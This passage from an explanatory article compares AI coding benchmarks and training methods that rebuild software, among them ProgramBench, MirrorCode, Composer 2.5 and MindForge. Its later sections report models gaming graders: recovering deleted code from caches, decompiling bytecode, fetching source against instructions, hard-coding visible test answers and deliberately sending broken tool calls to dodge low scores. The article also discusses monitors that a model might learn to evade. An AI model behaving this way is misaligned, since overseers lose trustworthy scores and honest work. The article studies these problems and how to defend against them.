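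On the other hand, tests overlap. If the 770 tests came in groups of ten that always passed or failed together, they would be equivalent to only 77 independent tests. A copy that is wrong on 1% of inputs would then pass the whole suite 46% of the time instead of 0.04%. The same model also wrote most of the tests in every suite. If it tends to overlook some combination of options, another thousand tests from it may not cover that combination either.

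Catching a faulty program can depend on a single test. Of the mutants that Egashira and colleagues kept, 73% failed exactly one test, in suites with a median of 679 tests. Without that test, the faulty program would have scored 100%. Natural mistakes are probably less isolated, because the researchers reworked the mutants to break as little else as possible. Before the rework, 32% failed exactly one test.

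One mutant is a version of cmatrix, a program that fills the terminal with falling characters as in the film *The Matrix*. The mutant works normally except that it aborts when the user asks for all the characters in bold. It would pass any test suite that doesn't test that option.

In a benchmark, an occasional false pass makes a score slightly too high, and the ProgramBench team can add tests when it finds one. Training on such tasks carries the further risk that an agent could learn, over thousands of tasks, to skip the kinds of behavior the suites regularly leave out, because it gets no reward for getting them right. Neither group of researchers tested whether this happens.

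### Scores since May 2026

Yang and colleagues first evaluated nine models using the same simple scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. Each attempt was limited to six hours and 1,000 steps. No model resolved any task. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on six programs, or 3% of the tasks. Mostly the same programs were hard for every model, and all the models did better on small utilities such as the file manager nnn than on FFmpeg or the PHP interpreter.

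In 98.1% of the 1,800 attempts, the agent submitted its program voluntarily rather than running out of time, although none of the programs was a complete copy. GPT-5.4 used a median of 17 commands per task, compared with 868 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and usually wrote nearly all its code in one step. Mechanize hoped replication training would correct habits such as settling for a result that looks good enough, which these attempts suggest was common.

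GPT-5.5 resolved the first task, cmatrix, within a week of the launch. Lieret (2026), a co-author of the benchmark, reported that the model succeeded at both its high and extra-high reasoning settings, writing the program in C at one and in Python at the other. Yang said the team rates cmatrix as one of the easiest tasks, based on the amount of code and the number of dependencies.

The leaderboard of May 11, 2026, published in ProgramBench's *Can language models rebuild programs from scratch?* (2026), shows how much the reasoning setting mattered:

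| Model and reasoning setting | Tasks resolved | Tasks with at least 95% of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 0.5% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 0.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.5, default | 0% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, extra high | 0% | 4.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, default | 0% | 3.0% |

GPT-5.5 came close to solving nine times as many tasks at the highest setting as at the default. All the launch results used default settings, so they probably understated what those models could do.

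Scores in the second column are easier to improve than those in the first, but they can hide many failed tests. A copy of a program with 770 tests can fail 38 of them and still count toward the second column, and with the largest suite it can fail more than 700. ProgramBench ranks models by resolved tasks first. It calls the average share of tests passed "extremely misleading" as a headline figure, because every suite includes very easy tests, such as checking whether an option exists.

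The models had certainly seen the source code of these programs during training, since all of it is public. The ProgramBench team did not worry about this in May, partly because the scores were so low, but that reason gets weaker as scores rise. The team also had models write their copies in a different language from the original (see the section on MirrorCode).

In May, Yang guessed that a model would resolve 80% of the tasks in 12 to 18 months. By October, newer models could pass most of the tests under easier conditions, in which Egashira and colleagues gave agents a written specification instead of the original program. GPT-6 Astra's programs passed an average of 92.7% of the tests, and Claude Opus 5's passed an average of 91.8%.

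These figures are not comparable with the leaderboard's because Egashira and colleagues derived the specifications from the tests, so the agents knew in detail which behavior mattered. In ProgramBench, an agent has to discover this by experiment. Yang thinks this makes the benchmark partly a test of curiosity, since good engineering can't make up for behavior the agent never discovered. The high scores with a specification fit that view, although nobody ran the same models both with and without one.

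### What the grader ignores

ProgramBench does not measure speed or memory use, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a copy could be orders of magnitude slower than the original and still pass. Yet speed is central to the purpose of some of the programs. The developers of a compression algorithm, a CSS parser and a LaTeX formatter on the list all describe their software as "extremely fast". In the launch experiment, models wrote 36% of their copies in Python, which usually runs much more slowly than Rust or C.

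A lab could add these measurements fairly easily. The original program provides a standard for speed as well as output, so the grader could time both programs on the same input and take points off a copy that is, say, ten times slower.

Code quality is harder to measure because there is no output to compare. Yang and colleagues compared the 207 copies that passed at least 75% of their tests with the original programs. The median copy had 1,173 lines of code and three files, compared with 3,068 lines and 15 files for the original. The models also wrote fewer, longer functions. A typical program by Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 44 functions averaging 35 lines, while the original had 182 averaging 24.

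Shorter code is not necessarily worse. Some of these copies lacked up to a quarter of the tested behavior, the originals contain features that no test covers, and Python generally needs fewer lines than C for the same job. But long functions packed into a few files tend to make a program harder to change, and a model loses no points for writing this way.

More tests of the same kind would not help. *Skeleton Coding* (2026) proves this for any requirement that does not show up in a program's output. Let B be the set of programs that behave exactly like the original, and let G be the smaller set that also meets the extra requirement, such as being easy to maintain. Every program in B passes every possible correct test, so the probability that an agent's program passes is at least P(B). It follows that

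P(G, given that all tests pass) ≤ P(G) / P(B)

For example, if an agent writes an exact copy in 20% of its attempts and a maintainable exact copy in 5%, the chance that a copy with a perfect score is maintainable can't exceed 25%, however many tests there are. Raising that limit requires changing what the agent tends to write. In the paper's experiments, instructions about code structure reduced the erosion of code quality, while more detailed instructions about behavior sometimes made it worse.

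A training lab could also reward good structure directly. It would need a person or another model to judge the code, because comparing the copy's source with the original's would penalize sensible designs that differ from the original. A model judge, which Mechanize uses in some of its tasks, is the kind of grader that DeepSeek avoided.

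## MirrorCode: how large a program agents can rebuild

In April 2026, *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) presented early results as evidence that AI could already do some coding tasks that would take a person weeks. By contrast, no model in the May launch experiment of ProgramBench, a similar benchmark, could fully rebuild even a small program. METR, which measures how well AI systems carry out complex tasks on their own, funded MirrorCode and developed it with Epoch AI.

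Mechanize wants replication training to supply long-horizon tasks. MirrorCode is a good test of that idea because it gives agents enough time and money to make a serious attempt at rebuilding large programs.

### A benchmark that shows most of its tests

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* has 25 target command-line programs, including Unix utilities, compression tools and programming language interpreters. As in ProgramBench, the agent gets the documentation, can run the original program but not read it, and has no internet access. It has to write its copy in an assigned language.

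The agent also sees most of the tests and can use a provided tool to score its program on them without ending the attempt. Epoch AI hides the rest, an average of 34% of the total. If every test were visible, an agent could store the expected outputs in a table and look them up.

Each program has hundreds to thousands of tests, which come from the developers' test suites, real-world data and language models. To pass a test, the copy must print exactly the same text as the original, including error messages. The agent solves the task only if its program passes every test, visible and hidden.

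In the evaluation published in June 2026, an attempt at a small or medium program could use up to a billion tokens, and no attempt had a time limit. When the record of an attempt outgrew the model's context window, the scaffold condensed it so the agent could continue.

Tom Adamczewski, the benchmark's main engineer, was looking for a type of task that could be made much harder without changing the method. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, he describes a range of programs from ten-line utilities to the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines. A lab could train an agent on larger programs as it improves.

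### Rebuilding gotree in 14 hours

Epoch's main example is gotree, a program for editing and analyzing phylogenetic trees, which are branching diagrams of how species evolved from common ancestors. It has more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of Go code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251.

The best copies of gotree passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing only on an unusual case in a little-used command that changes date annotations. Epoch AI considers these copies nearly perfect, but strictly speaking, they do not solve the task.

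If all 16 attempts in an RL group each failed one test under all-or-nothing grading, the lab would spend about $4,000 and the model would learn nothing. With partial credit, when every attempt is nearly perfect, a difference of one or two tests can affect training as much as a large difference would in another group, because the advantage formula divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

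Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild gotree. At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours, which would make the agent 6 to 49 times as fast. The agent cost $251, or $0.37 to $3.14 for each hour the engineer would need.

These human times are guesses. Before the benchmark's release, Adamczewski said on Epoch AI's podcast that the team had no data on them. He was discussing a program that converts Markdown, a simple way of formatting text, into web pages. The original has about 16,000 lines of C. He guessed that an experienced engineer would need several weeks to rebuild it, but called this "extremely speculative".

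The time would depend heavily on the engineer. One who already knew the file formats of evolutionary biology would start well ahead of one who had to learn them. Tracking down the last few mismatches could take longer than writing most of the commands.

Line counts do not narrow the range much. One target program, qsv_select, selects and reorders the columns of a table, yet Clark lists it at 87,000 lines in *Import AI 466*. That figure presumably includes the rest of the toolkit the command belongs to.

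This matters for Mechanize's plan because the plan measures training material in hours of human work. Gotree could be worth anywhere from 80 hours to more than eight times that. Even at the low end, it counts as a long-horizon task.

### Programs that agents still fail to rebuild

Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate in the June evaluation, at 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. GPT-5.5 reached 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32%. Epoch estimated that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and rebuilt only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. Failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests.

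Across all models and attempts, agents produced at least one perfect copy of 17 of the 25 programs. For another four, they produced a copy that passed more than 99% of the tests. Agents did worst on ruff, which checks and formats Python code. Clark also lists the mathematics package giac_subset and the email authentication library mailauth among the programs agents struggled with most.

Reports seem to conflict on whether any model has rebuilt the largest programs. The Decoder reported that no model solved any of them. But in a passage that Clark quotes, the MirrorCode team writes that Opus 4.7 successfully rebuilt pkl, a configuration language from Apple with 61,000 lines of code. In the same passage, the team also counts nearly perfect copies of gotree as successes, so the copy of pkl may have been only nearly perfect too.

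On one of the largest tasks, an agent worked for 19 days without human help, at a cost of $2,600. A few runs like that are affordable for a benchmark. In RL, a group of 16 runs would cost more than $40,000, and the lab would wait almost three weeks before it could use the scores. Newer models are not always cheaper. On the same tasks, Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Opus 4.1, but GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5.

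Epoch AI has since changed the rules for its regularly updated leaderboard. The leaderboard now leaves out the ten small programs and has models rebuild the other 15 in two languages, generally Go and Ada, with three attempts at each. An attempt can use up to ten billion tokens and run for up to seven days, so the 19-day run would now exceed the time limit.

Leaderboard scores therefore can't be compared with those from June. If Opus 4.7 solved all ten small programs in June, and every program counted equally, its overall score of 56% would correspond to about 27% on the other 15.

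### Why ProgramBench looked so much harder

Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks in MirrorCode and none in ProgramBench, so most of the gap must come from how the two benchmarks work.

| | MirrorCode, June 2026 | ProgramBench, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 25 | 200 |
| Tests the agent can see | 66% on average | None |
| Time limit | None | Six hours |
| Other limit | A billion tokens for small and medium programs | 1,000 steps |
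| Output required | Exactly the same text | Varies by test |
| Programming language | Assigned | Agent's choice |

The obvious explanation is the budget. Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 on each ProgramBench task and about 66 times as much on gotree. It also worked on gotree for 14 hours, more than twice ProgramBench's time limit.

But agents rarely reached the limits in ProgramBench, and Yang and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 never did. Raising the limits would have made little difference unless something also made the model keep working.

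In MirrorCode, the visible tests provide that reason. An agent that still fails 50 of them knows that its program is unfinished and where to look. In ProgramBench, the agent has to think of an input that exposes a flaw, run both programs on it and notice the difference.

Opus 4.7 did little exploring of the original programs in ProgramBench. It used a median of 157 commands per task, and about 23% of its steps examined the original program. That suggests it used roughly 35 commands to explore a program that typically has 770 hidden tests. One command can run a program several times, but the model could still easily have missed behavior that the tests check.

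Visible tests also make a perfect score more likely. Suppose a program has 770 tests and the agent's copy has a 99.5% chance of passing each hidden one, independently of the others. If all the tests are hidden, the copy passes every one with probability

0.995^770 ≈ 2%

If only 34% are hidden and the agent has fixed every failure it can see, 262 tests remain in doubt, and the probability is

0.995^262 ≈ 27%

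Fixing the visible failures should also fix some hidden ones. If that raises the chance of passing each hidden test to 99.9%, the copy gets a perfect score 77% of the time.

Program size explains less, because the median ProgramBench program is only about half as long as gotree, and models failed even on the smallest programs at launch.

The programs' functions matter more. MirrorCode scores a copy only on the text it prints, and Epoch AI is confident that agents have enough information to solve every task. ProgramBench includes FFmpeg, which handles many video and audio formats. A user manual does not explain how to decode them, so an agent would have to remember the formats or work them out from sample files.

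Yang and colleagues' defense is that the agent can run any tested command on the original program. This works well for a simple utility, but for a video format, the correct output may reveal little about the method that produced it.

The faulty tests that Egashira and colleagues later removed may also have lowered scores, since a single faulty test can make a perfect score impossible.

Strictness can't explain the gap. Both benchmarks require a perfect score, but MirrorCode requires an exact text match in every test, while some of ProgramBench's tests are more lenient.

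Reporting differences add to the contrast. MirrorCode counts a program among its 17 successes if any model rebuilt it perfectly in any attempt, whereas ProgramBench gave each model one attempt per task. This does not affect the comparison for Opus 4.7, because its 56% is an average.

The most likely explanation is therefore that visible tests led agents to use their large budgets, and that the programs were better suited to the method. Showing agents two-thirds of ProgramBench's tests and measuring how much their scores rise would check this directly. Egashira and colleagues got high scores with specifications based on the tests, which is consistent with this explanation, but they used newer models.

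### Could the models have remembered the programs?

Like ProgramBench, MirrorCode uses open-source programs that the models had probably seen in pretraining. An agent that remembers how gotree works needs to discover less by experiment, so its success would be weaker evidence that it could rebuild unfamiliar software.

Epoch AI screened its programs for signs that models had memorized them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed to rebuild some that did. Memorization is therefore unlikely to explain most of the results, although Epoch AI accepts that it may have helped. A model can also remember a program's general design without being able to recite its code, and this kind of memory is harder to detect.

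To test whether models relied on reciting the source code, Yang and colleagues had them write in a different language from the original's. Reciting would then be useless, so models that relied on it should have done worse. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did score noticeably lower, but all three GPT models improved by 4.2%, and the other models' scores barely changed.

Memorization can't explain why the GPT models improved. Yang and colleagues suggest that models are poor at choosing the language that suits them best, and that the restriction pushed some of them toward a better choice. The share of copies written in Python rose from 36% to 51%. By the same reasoning, the Claude models may have done worse either because they could no longer reproduce code from memory or because they had to give up a language that suited them.

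The experiment is also a weaker test than it seems. Models had already chosen a different language half the time in the original runs, so the new rule made no difference to those choices. Nor can the experiment rule out that a model remembers the original program and translates it as it writes. MirrorCode's Ada tasks have the same weakness, since a model that remembers gotree in Go could translate it into Ada.

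Models have probably seen a lot of code from FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter, yet those were among the hardest ProgramBench programs for every model. Both are also very large, so familiarity may still have helped a little, but it clearly didn't make them easy to rebuild.

Memorization could do more damage in training than in a benchmark. If an agent earns its reward by recalling a program's source code, RL reinforces recall rather than investigating how the program behaves. Labs could reduce the risk by choosing obscure programs or ones released after the model's pretraining data was collected.

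### Persistence with and without visible failures

Mechanize hopes that long replication tasks will teach agents to keep going when work gets difficult. MirrorCode shows that they can already do so for days. It is less clear whether they would persist without tests to show what was still wrong.

*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 essay, explains why agents do so well when they can easily check their own work. They can make a change, run the tests and correct mistakes, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project. The essay estimates that the task length at which agents succeed half the time, measured in human time, is about 20 times longer for tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than for METR's usual tasks.

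A reply to the essay raises doubts about whether such tasks really are long. It imagines a large supply of programmers who each work on the project for a few days and then leave. Each one picks a failing test, runs the original program to see the correct behavior, fixes the copy and checks that nothing else has broken. If the group could finish the program this way, nobody would need to keep the whole project in mind for months, and the real horizon might be only a few days or a week. The essay's author considers this reasonably likely.

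A reader of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) made a related objection, that most MirrorCode programs are collections of standard functions that an agent can write one at a time. gotree, with its 40-odd commands, seems to fit that description. Programs built around difficult algorithms are harder to divide up, which may be why agents struggled with the mathematics package giac_subset.

Opus 4.7 still had to organize a large program and add to it for 14 hours without breaking what already worked, but it could keep using the visible tests to find the next thing to do. On ProgramBench, where the same model could run the original but saw no tests, it stopped after an average of 93 calls to the model and submitted incomplete programs. The two benchmarks use different programs, so the comparison only suggests that visible tests help the model keep working.

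Agents may stop even sooner when there is no original program to consult. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes an attempt to automate AI safety research, where no test fails if an agent leaves out an important experiment. Opus 4.5 often skipped large parts of a project.

MirrorCode-style training would therefore probably make agents better at working through a long list of known failures. To teach an agent to find its own mistakes, a lab could hide all the tests, as ProgramBench does. The agent would then have to decide what to check and when to stop, which is closer to open-ended work. But it would earn a perfect score less often. It could also still settle any question about what its program should do by running the original, whereas a researcher or product designer has no original to run.

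## Cursor's Composer 2.5: rebuilding deleted features and finding shortcuts

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, used this idea in training its own commercial coding model, Composer 2.5, which it released in May 2026. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how agents deleted features from working software and the model had to put them back. The model sometimes did so by finding traces of the deleted code.

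### Removing a feature to make a task

An agent starts with a codebase with a large set of tests. It deletes code and files so that one testable feature disappears while the rest of the software still works. Composer then has to write the feature again, and the tests supply the reward.

Suppose a spreadsheet program has 1,000 tests, and 40 of them check that it can export a table as a PDF. All 1,000 pass before the export feature is deleted. Afterward, those 40 should fail and the other 960 should still pass, which a computer can confirm without anyone reading the code. If all 1,000 pass once Composer has rebuilt the feature, the export works in the ways the tests check, and nothing else they cover has broken.

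The existing tests are the oracle, as in Commit0. Commit0 emptied every function in a library, but feature deletion leaves most of the code for the model to read. In the spreadsheet example, the model can see how the program stores cells and how its other export formats work. Composer therefore has to fit new code into someone else's design, which is a large part of everyday programming, whereas an agent in ProgramBench has to design everything itself.

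The tasks are also shorter. Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* covers the previous model, Composer 2. In it, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks AI says a practice session might take five to ten minutes, or longer for a long task. Rebuilding gotree, by comparison, took 14 hours. Short sessions make it practical to run many attempts at a single task, and Dzhulgakov mentions 16 or even 128.

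Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says in the same interview that Cursor buys no environments from vendors, because a model can install the dependencies of a GitHub repository and turn the repository into a working environment. A large codebase has many features, so it can yield many deletion tasks.

Once Composer was solving most of its training problems, it had little left to learn from them, so Cursor selected and created harder ones as training went on.

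### What Cursor has not published

Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, but has not given the number for either model. Feature deletion was one of several methods Cursor used to create these tasks, and the company has not said how many came from each.

The effect of feature deletion alone is also unknown, because Cursor changed other parts of the training at the same time. For example, it inserted short written hints at points where the model had gone wrong, and trained the model to act as it would have with the hint. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the finished model came third on an independent index of coding benchmarks, behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Measuring what the deletion tasks contributed would require a second training run without them.

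According to the same article, Cursor did not disclose which model generated the tasks. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists correctness, succinctness and conformance to software engineering principles as reward criteria, but Cassano declined to discuss the reward signal in the interview.

### Traces of the deleted code

As Composer 2.5 improved, it found increasingly sophisticated shortcuts. In one task, it worked out the format of a cache file left by a Python type checker and recovered the signature of a deleted function (its name and the inputs it takes). In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct the interface of a third-party library.

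Finding a function's signature helps because many tests call the function by name. If the task description leaves the name out, even a model that fully understands the feature can fail, so some of these shortcuts may be a sign of unfair tasks as well as cheating by the model. A human engineer might be praised for restoring a lost function from a cache, but in training, the model gets rewarded for searching the disk when the task was supposed to teach it to write the feature.

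Replication tasks invite shortcuts because the answer already exists. A deleted feature may survive in compiled files, caches, the project's version history or a public copy online. The agent that deletes the feature also has conflicting goals: it must remove every clue without breaking the rest of the software. ProgramBench's early cleanup agents had an easier job because they had only one program to preserve, but they still missed caches and build files.

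Bug-fixing benchmarks have the same weakness when they use bugs that developers have since fixed. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports Cursor's audit of one such benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. When Cursor removed the project history and restricted internet access, Composer 2.5's score fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, the largest drop among the models tested. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

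We can't tell from the audit whether the deletion tasks caused Composer's drop, because Opus 4.8 also lost 14 points and Cursor didn't run the same comparison on a Composer trained without those tasks. Jain reports that the model attempted reward hacking more often when it was prompted to keep working without stopping. Mechanize wants replication training to teach persistence, which may also make an agent look harder for shortcuts to the answer.

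### ProgramBench with the internet switched on

Yang and colleagues measured how often agents cheat when they can easily look up the source code. They gave four models unrestricted internet access on ProgramBench tasks but explicitly told them not to look it up. Nine AI judges from three model families then read the record of each attempt, and the researchers counted a task as cheating if at least five judges found a violation.

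| Model | Tasks flagged as cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% |

For the three stronger models, looking up source code made up 79% to 95% of the flagged attempts. Some agents cloned the original repository, while others installed the project through a package manager, which downloads the same code less obviously.

The judges disagreed with one another on 40% to 57% of these three models' tasks, so the percentages in the table are rough. Across all four models, the judges' agreement was 0.57 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

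Much of the disagreement was about what should count as cheating. While rebuilding a program called handlr, Sonnet 4.6 read the source code of libraries that such a program might use, which happened to be on the machine. Five judges called this cheating, and four considered it legitimate because the agent had not read handlr's own code. On another task, the same model read public documentation for the project's published package. Five judges considered this legitimate, and four called it cheating.

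Stricter instructions did not solve the problem. Yang and colleagues report that more capable models kept finding workarounds the instructions did not cover, and sometimes seemed unsure whether an action was allowed. The team eventually stopped policing internet use and cut off access entirely.

### Closing off the shortcuts

Blocking the network stops an agent from downloading the original program or its source. This works for ProgramBench and MirrorCode, whose programs can run offline, but less well for Cursor, which wants training to resemble real use, where the agent can search the web. Composer 2's training environments sent internet traffic through a proxy that enforced rules on individual requests. Filtering traffic this way is harder to get right than blocking all of it. The stricter setup in Cursor's audit still allowed access to package registries, and agents in ProgramBench had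 used package managers to get source code.

Making the reference program execute-only stops the agent from decompiling it. Cursor can't do this with a codebase that the model is supposed to read and edit, and Java has to read bytecode to run it. After deleting a feature, a lab could at least copy the remaining source files into a fresh container without the old caches, much as ProgramBench carries over only the compiled executable.

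Hidden tests guard against lookup tables. In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 30 large programming tasks, one agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that only recognized the visible test inputs.

In SpecBench, the visible tests check features one at a time, while the hidden tests combine them. For a database, a visible test might sort rows or join two tables, and a hidden test would do both in one query. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but on programs of more than 25,000 lines the gap between visible and hidden scores reached 100 percentage points. SpecBench counts the whole gap as reward hacking, although some of it must come from honest mistakes in connecting the features. Either way, hidden tests catch more if they differ in kind from the visible ones. Holding back a random third of similar tests would expose a lookup table of memorized answers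 but might miss a database that can't combine its features.

ProgramBench deletes files identical to the original program before grading, to stop agents from submitting a thin wrapper around it. MirrorCode copies the agent's code to a separate sandbox that doesn't contain the original, so a wrapper can't call it. MirrorCode's method is more robust because it doesn't depend on recognizing every copy. It also keeps the agent away from the scoring process, which compares the program's logged output with the original's.

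Epoch AI tested MirrorCode's defenses by telling agents to cheat to get a high score. None succeeded against the current version of the scaffold. These defenses can't stop a model from remembering the original code, a problem discussed in the section on MirrorCode.

### From a benchmark to millions of attempts

A model makes 200 attempts in ProgramBench and 90 on MirrorCode's current leaderboard. DeepSeek's first training run made more than five million. If an agent stumbles on some flaw in the grader once in every 10,000 attempts, the chance that it shows up in a run of 200 is

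1 − 0.9999^200 ≈ 2%

In five million attempts, it would show up about 500 times even if the model learned nothing from it, but RL would reinforce it. Composer 2's training never used the same prompt twice, which limits how much a model can gain from a trick that works on only one task, but a habit of searching caches works on many.

The red-team result is encouraging but can't rule out rare flaws. If n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After a thousand failures, the rate could still be 0.3%, or 15,000 successes in five million attempts. Agents told to cheat should succeed at it more often than agents trying to do the task, so the real risk at the start of training is probably lower. But it could rise during training, because the model gets better at whatever has worked before.

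A grader does not have to be perfect to be useful. Suppose a model solves a task honestly in a fraction h of its attempts and cheats successfully in a fraction c. The share of its successes that come from cheating is

c / (h + c)

If c is 1%, cheating accounts for 2% of successes when the model honestly solves half the tasks, and for half of successes when it honestly solves only 1%. Hard tasks therefore need much tighter defenses than easy ones, and Cursor made its tasks harder as Composer improved. Long replication tasks are the most vulnerable to cheating because agents rarely complete them.

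More effort per task does not reliably fix the problem. When Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues let agents keep revising their programs, the gap between visible and hidden scores persisted, and in several settings it grew. The experiment kept the models' weights fixed, so it is only indirect evidence about RL.

Cheating is also easy to overlook in training. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a model that cheats in a simulated environment "simply posts a higher score". They also describe a separate stage in which Cursor trains Composer on feedback from real users. Cursor had been discarding sessions with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by deliberately making a broken call when it was likely to fail the task. None of the defenses in ProgramBench or MirrorCode would have prevented this, because the flaw was in how Cursor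 processed the scores.

A person or an AI monitor therefore has to read the records of training attempts. Cursor used AI agents to find Composer 2.5's shortcuts. The evidence on how well such monitors work is mixed. *EvilGenie* (Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used short contest problems on which cheating was easy. It found that an AI judge was highly effective in clear-cut cases and that hidden tests added little. ProgramBench's judges struggled because many of their cases were not clear-cut. If a lab deducts points whenever a monitor flags an attempt, the monitor becomes part of the grader, and the model may learn to get past it too.

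No network access, an unreadable original, hidden tests and separate scoring together look strong enough to start training on whole programs, provided the lab keeps checking for new tricks and blocking them. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Epoch AI trained a model against their own defenses, so how long they would hold is unknown. Feature-deletion tasks are more likely to leak the answer, because the model needs to read and build the code around the deleted feature.

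The habit can also persist outside the training environment. Rajendhran's *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench* describes a private benchmark that the coding company Superconductor built from its own past work. Agents retrieved the original solution in 49 of 339 attempts. After the company removed the later project history and blocked GitHub, Composer 2.5 fell from 8th place to 16th. Only Composer 2.5 and Cursor's Auto mode still tried to fetch the missing history.

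Cursor developed its next model, Grok 4.5, with SpaceXAI. *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes a more elaborate process, in which engineers specify a problem and how to verify a solution, and large groups of agents then build, test and refine the environment. On Superconductor's benchmark, Grok 4.5 retrieved the original solution in 20 of 30 attempts before the company closed the leaks.

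## MindForge: training on rebuilt programs, testing on other coding work

Composer's scores can't show what Cursor's deletion tasks contributed. *MindForge* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of this kind of training. Chen, Chang and colleagues trained a model only on attempts to rebuild whole programs, and compared its scores on seven benchmarks of other coding work before and after.

The model improved on all seven, which is encouraging for Mechanize's claim that practice at copying software builds broader skills. But the model learned by imitating a stronger model, and no grader scored either model's work during training.

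### Five steps from repository to environment

Chen and colleagues work at Huawei Canada and two Canadian universities. They automated the construction of environments in five steps:

1. **Select repositories.** The team took 2,235 projects from public lists of recommended command-line programs, left out those used in ProgramBench, and fixed each project at one version.
2. **Screen them.** An agent reads the code and documentation without running anything. It rejects programs that need the internet, passwords or special hardware, and programs whose behavior would be hard to check. This left 1,206.
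3. **Find a way to build the program.** A second agent writes a script that compiles the program from a clean copy of its source. It also records a few commands with sample inputs.
4. **Build it again and compare.** Ordinary code runs the script in a fresh sandbox, then runs the recorded commands on both compiled versions. Their output and exit codes must match exactly.
5. **Check for leaked source.** A scan looks for readable source code in the executable and in the files the agent will see. The second agent gets a chance to fix any leak, and the pipeline drops programs that still have one.

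The screening agent was too strict at first and rejected useful programs because their documentation contained web addresses or they had an optional online feature. After the team loosened the rules, a file converter that could also download files would pass. A tool for adjusting a screen's backlight still failed because it had to write to the hardware.

The pipeline produced 1,002 working programs in 15 languages. The team used 562 of them for training, nearly all written in Go, Rust or C.

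The comparison in step four only confirms that the original program builds reliably, and its few commands can't replace a full test suite. MindForge therefore skipped the grader, the most laborious part of making a replication task.

### Learning from another model's attempts

GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, attempted to rebuild these programs using the mini-SWE-agent scaffold. As in ProgramBench, it could run the original program but not read its source code.

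Chen and colleagues kept an attempt if GLM-5.2 declared it finished and the code compiled. They did not test whether the copy behaved like the original, because they saw no clear threshold for success. This gave them 1,001 trajectories, fewer than two per program, averaging 182 turns and 177,000 tokens each.

They then repaired some of the trajectories. If a server error had interrupted an attempt, they replayed its commands in a fresh sandbox and let GLM-5.2 continue from there. They also deleted malformed tool calls and had GLM-5.2 rewrite any later reasoning that referred to them. They left ordinary programming mistakes in. A build or test failed in 736 of the trajectories, and in 627 of those GLM-5.2 edited its code soon afterward.

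The student was Qwen3.6-27B, a model from Alibaba with 27 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues trained it on the 973 trajectories that fit within a length limit, going through them eight times. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to predict each next token of a given text:

loss = −average of log p(next token, given everything before it)

The average covers only what GLM-5.2 wrote, such as its reasoning and commands. It leaves out the sandbox's output because the student doesn't need to produce that.

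Imitation avoids RL's problem with sparse rewards because the student learns from every token GLM-5.2 wrote, even if every attempt at a program would have failed some test. But it needs a stronger model to imitate, so a lab that already has the strongest model would need another method to improve it.

Imitation can also pass on the teacher's faults. GLM-5.2 passes 64.6% of the tests in ProgramBench, so many of its copies of the training programs were probably incomplete too. In about 16% of the trajectories, by a rule-based count, it never tested its code after editing. In *ProgramGym*, Yang, Bao and colleagues (2026) criticize MindForge for treating incorrect copies as successes. They filtered their own trajectories by test results, and fine-tuning raised a newer Qwen model's ProgramBench score from 34.87% to 42.84%. However, they did not compare filtered with unfiltered data.

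Incorrect copies can still be useful for imitation, because the student learns the steps as well as the result. If an agent explores the original program carefully but leaves out one feature, its attempt still demonstrates careful exploration, though it also demonstrates stopping too soon.

GLM-5.2 may also have memorized some of the programs' code during pretraining. If it reproduced that code in an attempt, a student trained to imitate the attempt would be shown the right code without the investigation that would normally lead to it.

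On ProgramBench, training raised Qwen3.6-27B's average share of tests passed from 37.98% to 49.51%, closing 43% of the gap to its teacher. The gain was widespread, with the model improving on 152 of the 200 programs and getting worse on 43. It also made a perfect copy of cmatrix, the easy program that GPT-5.5 solved first. But it passed at least 95% of the tests on only five programs.

### Seven other benchmarks

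ProgramBench uses the same kind of task as the training, so the other seven benchmarks are better tests of transfer. This table lists them roughly by how similar they are to the training task, starting with the most similar. NL2Repo-Bench appears twice because Chen and colleagues ran it in two ways.

| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepoZero-C2Rust | Reproduce functions of a C or C++ library in Rust | 47.00% | 78.00% | 31.00 |
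| NL2Repo-Bench, with tests | Write a Python library from a requirements document and tests | 61.27% | 71.97% | 10.70 |
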